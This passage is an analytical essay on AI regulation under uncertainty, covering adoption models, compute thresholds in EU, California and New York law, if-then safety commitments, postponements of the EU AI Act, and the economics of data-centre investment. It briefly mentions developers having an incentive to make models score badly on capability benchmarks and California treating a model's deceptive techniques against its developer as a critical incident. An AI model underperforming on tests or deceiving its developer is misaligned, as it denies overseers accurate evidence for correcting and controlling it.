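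For AI policy, this means comparing the time needed to gather evidence with the time before harm becomes permanent. A six-month study of an AI tutor may be worth waiting for, because a school can stop using the tutor. The same delay may be too long if a developer plans to publish the weights of a possibly dangerous model next month. Making the early action easier to reverse also helps, for example by giving a rule an expiry date.

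### When waiting produces information

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker might learn something in the meantime. In the company's example, a 4% chance of learning the true return during the year justifies the delay if its only cost is discounting. But if delay also cuts the good return to 150, the chance has to be above 55%. A government that wants to postpone a decision should therefore be able to name the study or test it is waiting for.

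Some kinds of uncertainty may never go away. In *AI under great uncertainty*, Nordström (2021) applies the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's classification of uncertainty to AI policy. More research can reduce uncertainty about facts, such as how often a system makes mistakes, but it will not necessarily settle what a public service should value or what a decision problem includes. Nordström concludes that policymakers cannot expect time and new information to resolve the uncertainty about AI policy as a whole. That seems too pessimistic for many narrower decisions. A hospital, for example, can measure a system's error rate before buying it.

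Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will write a computer virus, but it is much harder to test there whether AI will replace workers, because that depends on how employers, customers and workers respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Economists who model the adoption of AI reach opposite conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about where information about harms comes from.

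### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the new technology's capability.

Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous and λ the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology reveals itself, the probability after *t* years is

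μ(*t*) = μ₀e^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability that the new technology will cause a disaster (μ₀) at 20%. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year (λ), so it would take 20 years to appear on average. If none has occurred, the probability falls to 13% after ten years and 8% after 20. A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

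Their most surprising result is that faster technological growth can justify slower adoption. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse and moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

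In the model, faster progress slows adoption only in the later stages, when the more dangerous sectors are deciding whether to adopt. With the same numbers, the paper's formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about 18. By year 40 the order has reversed, and about 30% of sectors should be using the faster technology, compared with nearly 80% for the slower one.

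The case for delay depends mainly on the assumption that society learns as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If society learned faster, so that a technology's danger became apparent after two years on average instead of 20, the formula would give full adoption of the slower-growing technology in under 12 years. The result about growth also requires large damages. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces there, faster growth should speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on the assumptions, so the 40 and 60 years should not be read as a timetable for AI.

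They also find that companies adopt the technology too early when other people bear part of the damage. A tax could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector. A single rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, which is a problem if it is profitable in the sectors where it is most dangerous to the public. In that case, the government could keep the technology out of those sectors until a set date and let companies in other sectors decide when to adopt it.

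### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead uses a two-period model in which people are more likely to discover that a system is harmful the more widely it is used. If nobody uses the system, nobody learns whether it is harmful, so waiting has no option value.

Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each period, *d* the larger damage if the system is harmful, and μ the probability that it is. Without any learning, a planner should adopt the system only if μ is below *b*/*d*. If the planner can learn from use and withdraw a harmful system after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile as long as

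μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*),

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but this appears to be a slip, since Gans's own expression for the planner's payoff gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a δ of 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 25% to 39%. Above 25%, the planner accepts a loss on average in the first period in return for finding out whether the system is safe.

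The next table shows what share of full adoption a planner should choose in the first period, given these numbers. An optimistic planner puts the probability of harm at 20% and a pessimistic one at 27%. The laboratory tests detect a real harm half the time.

| Source of learning | Reversible, 20% | Reversible, 27% | Irreversible, 20% | Irreversible, 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
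| Use | 100% | 100% | 69% | 45% |
| Laboratory tests | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, the pessimist adopts because of the chance to learn from use. If adoption is irreversible, the optimist holds back somewhat, while the pessimist still adopts in part. Laboratory tests give the optimist a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible, the case Acemoglu and Lensman describe. But if the tests would catch less than about 37% of real harms, the optimist should adopt at once.

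Gans's case for speed depends on learning that comes only from using the system, and it is strongest when a planner can withdraw the system afterwards. It is stronger for an AI tutor or a customer service agent than for a model whose weights anyone can download. It is also weaker when the potential harm is very large. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, learning from use would raise the acceptable probability of harm only from 1% to 1.9%. Gans's model also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period, which may be far too short for effects on children's learning or on democracy to appear.

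Gans's practical advice is more cautious than the 100% figures suggest. His Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments that could identify harms while it is still possible to limit them. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that early use might help society learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. For many everyday uses of AI, the two sides may disagree mainly about how large the experiments should be.

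### Regulating a developer that knows more

Both models assume that the planner sees the evidence. In practice, developers often see it first and may not share it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that does not know what, if anything, a developer will learn about a technology, or how quickly. The developer always wants to go further than the regulator would like, and development cannot be undone. The paper looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns.

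The best rule is a fixed fee for taking part, with no extra charge for further development up to a hard limit. For AI, the limit could be an amount of training compute. Below it, the developer can stop in response to bad news, and any evidence bad enough to make an eager developer stop would make the more cautious regulator want to stop too. A charge that rose with each step might make the developer stop too early.

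The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A developer that has had no accidents may become just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. If the harms are rare and extreme, both would expect a long period without accidents before a disaster. In their model, society's worst-case loss can be almost unlimited if there is no rule, or if there is only a tax that rises steadily with development.

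In a simple version, each unit of development is worth 1 if the technology is safe and −1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also suffers an extra loss of 0.1 times the square of the number of units. If both sides are initially 80% confident that the technology is safe, the formula sets the limit at 30 units and the fee at 18. The limit would be 15 if the regulator did not value the money from the fee. A government that sees AI regulation mainly as protection from harm should therefore set a lower limit than the basic formula gives.

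The result depends on the regulator preparing for the worst case and on the developer learning in private. A regulator with good information about what developers know could often do better by relaxing the limit for a technology that is clearly safe. Making developers pay for harm afterwards would reduce the conflict of interest, but would not remove it if the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

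Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a regulator that learns over time. The regulator should then adjust the limit, but only in response to what it has learned itself, because assurances from a developer that always prefers to continue are no guide to safety. In the simple version, a regulator that started out 90% confident would set the limit at 80 units instead of 30, and one that was only 60% confident would set it at 5. Good independent testing could therefore be valuable to developers as well as the public.

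## Writing rules that change as capability changes

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute as a trigger, not as the hard limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Developers may train models of any size, but above a certain amount of compute they must test, report or publish more. Lawmakers can let officials change that amount, tie a duty to a dangerous capability instead, or set dates when parts of a law begin, come up for review or end. All these methods are now in use, so there is some evidence of how they fail.

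### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match the most advanced models. The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test.

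| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish transparency reports, report incidents within 15 days; larger developers also publish a safety framework | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
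| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; larger developers also register | The state legislature |

Training compute is a popular trigger for rules because it is easier to measure than other inputs and tends to rise with capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, so they know early which rules will apply.

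The EU uses its compute threshold as a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP qualifies even though a much better one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ does not.

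The revenue test spares small companies the cost of a full safety framework, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up with no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and have to produce only incident reports and what the California Assembly's analysis calls a high-level transparency report.

### Counting the models above the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross each threshold. It assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that developers will spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release. It then divides this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts for the total released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

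| End of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The intervals contained the true counts for every year from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted their model to those years, so this is a weak test. Epoch AI's list is a better one. By mid-2025 it had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be, so the forecast was roughly on course. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios. The two forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

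The 2024 and 2026 rows show how quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. About as many models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 as had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and the forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2028 is similar, at 27 models. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore returns the number of models above it to roughly what it was two years earlier.

The number of companies grows more slowly than the number of models. Only 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI made eight of those models. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, wrote its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon catch far more than the most advanced models. A growing number of models puts much more strain on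 a regulator that must examine each one than on a regulator that mainly reviews each company's procedures.

The Act instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a measure that takes effect without a new law unless Parliament or the Council objects. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, although experts and national governments had urged one. The consolidated text of 27 July still had the original figure. Having the power to revise a rule quickly does not ensure that regulators will use it, and companies that have planned around the old threshold have some reason to prefer that it stay the same.

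California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 because more developers may meet them as computing improves, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But the department can only recommend changes, so the old definitions stay if the legislature is too busy or divided to act.

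### Why the same number means less each year

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability needs *C*₀ today and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*.

If a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could reproduce it two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slowest of these rates, or less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP at the fastest.

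A regulator who wants to keep covering that capability should therefore lower the threshold, but one who wants to keep the number of covered models manageable should raise it tenfold over the same two years. Even at the slow rate of improvement, the raised threshold would be about 90 times too high to catch the capability. Much of the argument about where to set the threshold comes from this conflict. Regulators who mainly fear that a model will help someone build a known kind of weapon should lower it, because that danger does not fall when a larger model appears. Those who worry more about abilities that nobody has yet seen should raise it as the frontier advances, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

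*The Closing Window* points out that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors or, at the extreme, on a single consumer graphics card. A rule based on training compute would then stop working, however low its threshold.

No current threshold counts the compute used to run a model, which creates a separate gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many answers. The smaller model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

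A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, and obtain similar abilities with much less compute. New York's original law covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version, signed in March 2026, uses California's definition and counts only the compute used in training. Both states include fine-tuning and other later training by the developer, but fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

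*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest when a threshold alone determines who has duties. It is less persuasive when officials can exempt models above the threshold and include models below it, provided they have the staff to look for dangerous models below it.

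### Other ways to draw the line

Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could staff for. In mid-2025 the largest model on Epoch's list was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would then have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate would have passed it.

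The moving line has two drawbacks. A company starting a training run cannot be sure its model will still be covered when the run ends, since a rival may complete a much larger run in the meantime. A model could also stop being covered without becoming any safer. GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been below the line by mid-2025. A regulator could avoid the second problem by applying the moving line only to new releases and keeping existing duties in place.

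In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the compute threshold regularly, with advice from expert groups. Another study in the collection proposed measuring capability directly, by combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This score would reflect improvements from better algorithms, but the suggested benchmarks include HumanEval and MATH, on which strong models already score close to the maximum. The regulator would have to replace the tests often, and developers would have an incentive to score badly on them.

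A third study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, looks at how many people use a model. Reach matters most for harms such as bias, which grow with use even if the model is not especially capable. It would be a poor trigger for rules on weapons risks, because a single user may be enough to cause harm.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment takes effect when a model has a specified dangerous capability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, proposed that developers state in advance which capabilities would require which protections. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent ordinary users from getting that help. If the protections were not ready, the developer would delay releasing the model or, if necessary,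 stop developing it.

Such a rule appeals to planners because people can agree on it while disagreeing about the forecast. Someone who thinks the capability is 20 years away gives up little by accepting the rule, because its burdensome part applies only if the capability appears. The rule works like the ministry's "prepared powers" and, like them, fails if the warning comes too late.

A developer can build in a margin. Suppose it tests its models every *k* months, needs *m* months to install the protections and expects the relevant ability to double every *D* months. To be ready in time, it should set the warning level below the dangerous level by a factor of

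2^((*k* + *m*)/*D*).

If a developer tests every six months, needs six months to prepare protections, and the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, that length could grow eightfold before the protections are ready. So if agents that could complete 40-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous, work on the protections should begin when agents can complete five-hour ones. A developer that assumed a seven-month doubling time would allow for growth of only 3.3 times and could be caught unprepared.

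Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, among the best-known of these promises, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, under which the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

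This exception is reasonable in that if one company stops and an equally capable rival carries on, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. But the exception applies in close races, where a pause is most valuable. If two companies both have such a clause and neither has a lead, neither pauses, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. A law that binds both, or an agreement that each can verify, could solve this problem, but a promise by one company cannot. Anthropic did delay its next model by six weeks later in the year, but at its own discretion.

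OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. The April 2025 version required protections before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for models at the "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, a decision covered in its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but it planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities.

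In this case the commitment changed what OpenAI did, and the company acted more than three weeks before it was sure. For a severe danger, "cannot rule out" is a better trigger than proof, because a model failing a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. This trigger will sometimes impose precautions on a harmless model. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the levels, ran the assessment and decided which protections were good enough. It could also change its framework, as Anthropic had done in February.

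Law can make such promises harder to drop. SB 53 makes larger developers publish a framework, but it sets no particular standard for the contents, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework. The law may still have some effect, because investors, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks and see when one changes.

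The EU has begun to add forecasts to these commitments. Its Code of Practice has companies define tiers of systemic risk, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for them to keep assessing whether their protections work. At a meeting with signatories, the Commission discussed having each company estimate when its future systems would exceed the highest risk tier any of its models had reached, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The Commission may also combine these forecasts across the industry. Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low, so officials should ask for ranges, score them afterwards and let companies with poor records use wider margins.

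### Start dates and postponements

A law can also change over time by taking effect in stages. The EU applied its bans on practices such as social scoring in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August, but the Commission could not fine those models' developers until 2 August 2026. It can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The year without fines gave companies time to adjust, but it left the rules without their main means of enforcement while several generations of models came out.

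The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Six days before the first date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

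The stated reasons were practical, and none concerned what AI could or could not do. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the law's introductory clauses cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies that follow the standards are legally presumed to comply, so many had been waiting for them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

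The Commission first proposed making the start of the duties depend on when the standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope explains. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent anyone from postponing the law by writing standards slowly, but they also mean the duties can start before the standards are ready. Most of the standards are still unfinished, and the same shortage could recur in late 2027.

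During the sixteen-month delay, the time horizon of AI agents would grow 16-fold if it doubled every four months, or about fivefold if it doubled every seven. The delay is less damaging than that growth might lead readers to expect, because the high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. A tool that rejects job applicants unfairly needs the same checks whether it runs on a model from 2024 or one from 2028. Rules based on use can stay relevant for longer than rules based on compute, though they may miss a general model that can do dangerous things the rules don't list.

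A transitional clause could matter more, because it applies the rules to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a product in November 2027 can avoid the duties for some time, and then has a reason not to improve the product. Lawmakers could limit this by giving older systems a deadline to comply.

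New York's RAISE Act took about 18 months to go from passage to its start date. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes, which became final on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The alignment saves companies some duplicated work, but it also makes both states depend on the same compute figure.

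Delaying the law's start was somewhat useful, because a law produces little information if it starts before anyone can receive its reports. By late November 2026, New York had opened a registration portal and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois's SB 315 phases in its requirements. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles California's law, but it also requires independent audits of whether developers comply, starting in 2028. By then, auditors will have a year of conduct to compare with each developer's published promises. Most of the models released in that year may already be obsolete, so the audits will be more useful for judging a company's procedures than any one model.

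### Reviews, expiry clauses and sandboxes

When a law comes up for review, it matters a lot what happens if legislators do nothing. California's yearly review leaves the law unchanged unless legislators act, while a rule with an expiry clause ends unless they renew it. The EU AI Act has a softer version of an expiry clause. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

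Legislatures often do nothing, so whether a rule expires or continues by default should depend on which mistake would do less harm. A burdensome restriction based on thin evidence is a good candidate for automatic expiry, because its supporters then have to produce better evidence to keep it. A duty to report serious incidents is a poor candidate, because it imposes little burden and, if it lapsed, the regulator would lose the data it needed to decide on renewal. A restriction set to expire in 2029 will do so whether AI progress has stalled or doubled in speed, so it is sensible to schedule a review before then and to hold it sooner if a stated test result occurs.

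A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system under official supervision before selling it widely, so regulators can learn from limited use, as Gans recommends. The Omnibus gave EU countries until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, a year later than the original Act required. Companies apply to join, so sandboxes are likely to attract careful firms with ordinary products. They are good for testing whether a rule is workable, but regulators will learn little from them about the worst behaviour in a market.

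### How much evidence should come first

The evidence dilemma has divided researchers who agree on many of the facts. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that policy should rest on rigorous evidence and that governments should help produce it. It recommends testing before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. On this view, a government should be slow to restrict a model for a danger that the model may not increase. For example, banning a model because it gives dangerous instructions would achieve little if a web search already gives the same instructions.

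Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies control much of the data and choose what to release. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can count wrong answers quickly, but the effects of AI on politics or on the concentration of power may take years to show. Officials who wait for evidence will therefore mostly learn about the harms that are easy to study.

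The threshold formula, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*), helps show what a given standard of proof implies. A government that acts only when it is 95% sure of a danger acts as though a needless rule would cost 19 times as much as failing to prevent the harm. That could be right for a ban on publishing model weights if the feared harm were small, but it is plainly wrong for a reporting duty that costs a large company a few salaries. The evidence required should therefore rise with the cost of the rule, and a general argument about whether AI policy needs "more evidence" cannot settle much.

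In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to restriction on other grounds. They doubt governments can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, and they think trying would make society more fragile by concentrating control and leaving everyone dependent on a few points of defence. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defences attackers must get past. For example, email filters stop many fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and AI tools that find software faults can help defenders repair them before attackers exploit them.

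Resilience is the most attractive approach if AI spreads slowly, because defenders then have years to adapt. It is harder to rely on alone if progress is fast. The Government Office for Science put the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about three months. Defenders with early access to a new closed model would have roughly that long to fix the faults it can find before anyone could download a similar tool. Hospitals and water companies often take longer than that to install an update. A temporary restriction, such as OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities, can support resilience by giving them more time. Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to object if such a limit became permanent.

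### Measures that all sides can accept

The camps overlap a good deal in practice, and Narayanan co-wrote the *Science* article. Casper and colleagues list 15 aims for rules that produce evidence, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues want much of the same information, and Narayanan and Kapoor also treat gathering evidence as a central goal of policy. The camps still disagree when a government proposes to forbid something or require approval before release.

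Reporting is the easiest part to adopt, but also the easiest to do badly. A developer may have to report the same serious incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If the two states used the same form, they could easily combine the results. The definitions also leave gaps. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer counts as a critical incident in California only if it happens outside testing. Regulators would learn more if companies also reported near misses during tests, perhaps in confidence. Aviation authorities learn a lot from such reports.

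Regulators also need people who can check what companies tell them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has used $55 million in donations and capital to set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will help the state review developers' safety frameworks. Skilled testers are useful in every scenario. They can show that a restriction is unnecessary and should end if progress is slow, or confirm, without relying on the developer's word, that an if-then trigger has been reached if progress is fast. To be independent, a testing centre needs a legal right to examine systems before release and funding that does not depend on the companies it tests.

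Incident reports are much more useful when they include figures on how much people use the systems. If reported accidents double in a year while use quadruples, accidents per use have halved, but a regulator that sees only the number of accidents may tighten the rules. Developers already record usage to bill their customers, so they could add approximate totals to each report with very little extra work.

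## Investing in computing capacity before demand is known

A company that orders a data centre has to commit a year or more before the building opens, often before anyone has trained the models that should attract its customers. It usually has to pay on the agreed date even if the customers come later, whereas the EU could postpone its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months when technical standards ran late.

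### What an idle year costs

The parts of a data centre lose value at very different speeds. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a large AI site costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power it can draw. Of this, $28 billion is for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and its power systems, and $2 billion for the grid connection.

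If the equipment lasts four years and everything else lasts 20, a finished one-gigawatt site that stands idle for a year loses about $7.7 billion of its value, including $7 billion for the equipment. An empty building with a grid connection would lose only $0.7 billion. Constructing the building too early therefore costs much less than buying the equipment too early.

Nobody is sure how long AI chips stay useful. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. Amazon also moved to six years, then returned to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI was advancing faster. These assumptions affect reported profits, since $100 billion of equipment costs $16.7 billion a year when spread over six years and $25 billion a year when spread over four. An investor comparing two companies should first recalculate both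 companies' profits using the same equipment life.

### Revenue that arrives a year late

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he was not buying far more compute. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted this forecast might order $1 trillion of compute a year, but Amodei said no hedge could save it if revenue reached only $800 billion. Fivefold annual growth from the same starting point would bring revenue to about $250 billion at the end of 2027. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports his conclusion in its headline that if the forecast is wrong by just a year, "then you go bankrupt".

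For example, a company might expect its revenue to double every year and sign fixed contracts for compute worth 80% of that expected revenue. Its revenue then does double every year, but the growth starts 12 months late.

| Year | Fixed contracts | Revenue on time | Profit | Revenue a year late | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 2 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
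| 3 | 320 | 400 | 80 | 200 | −120 |
| Total | 560 | 700 | 140 | 350 | −210 |

If the company started with 100 in cash, it would run out about a month into the third year, while its sales were still doubling.

The general rule is short. If revenue grows by a factor *g* each year and planned revenue is *m* times the fixed costs, the company breaks even as long as the delay in years is no longer than

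ln *m* / ln *g*.

The faster a company grows, the less delay a given profit margin can absorb. If planned revenue is one and a half times costs, a company that doubles its revenue every year can be seven months behind plan and still cover its costs. The limit is four months for a company that triples its revenue every year and two months for one that increases it tenfold.

Amodei described the business as a "hellish demand prediction problem". In his simplified version, a company buys $100 billion of compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes into research, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is only $75 billion, serving customers takes $25 billion of compute and the rest can go into research, but the company loses $25 billion. If demand is $240 billion, the company makes a $140 billion profit but has only $20 billion of compute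 left for research. So an AI company's profit in a given year may mainly show that it bought too little capacity.

Patel thought the caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. He argued that someone who expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years should want to buy trillions of dollars of compute, especially if a rival does. Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was heading there. It was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. His answer is consistent with his forecasts if the danger of buying a year too early matters more than the most likely date. It also suggests that a company's orders are a better guide to its confidence than its public forecasts.

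### What companies are spending and how they pay for it

The table shows capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in billions of dollars. The figures for 2022 to 2025, the 2027 estimates and Oracle's 2026 figure come from company accounts that Wachter and Wachter compiled. The other 2026 figures are the companies' plans in late October, from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

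| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The 2026 total was $755 billion when Wachter and Wachter wrote in June, so plans grew by roughly $40 billion in five months. Microsoft was the exception, cutting its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. No company had published a plan for 2027 by June, and estimates for that year rest on leases, contracts and revenue targets in company filings. Bank of America's estimate is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

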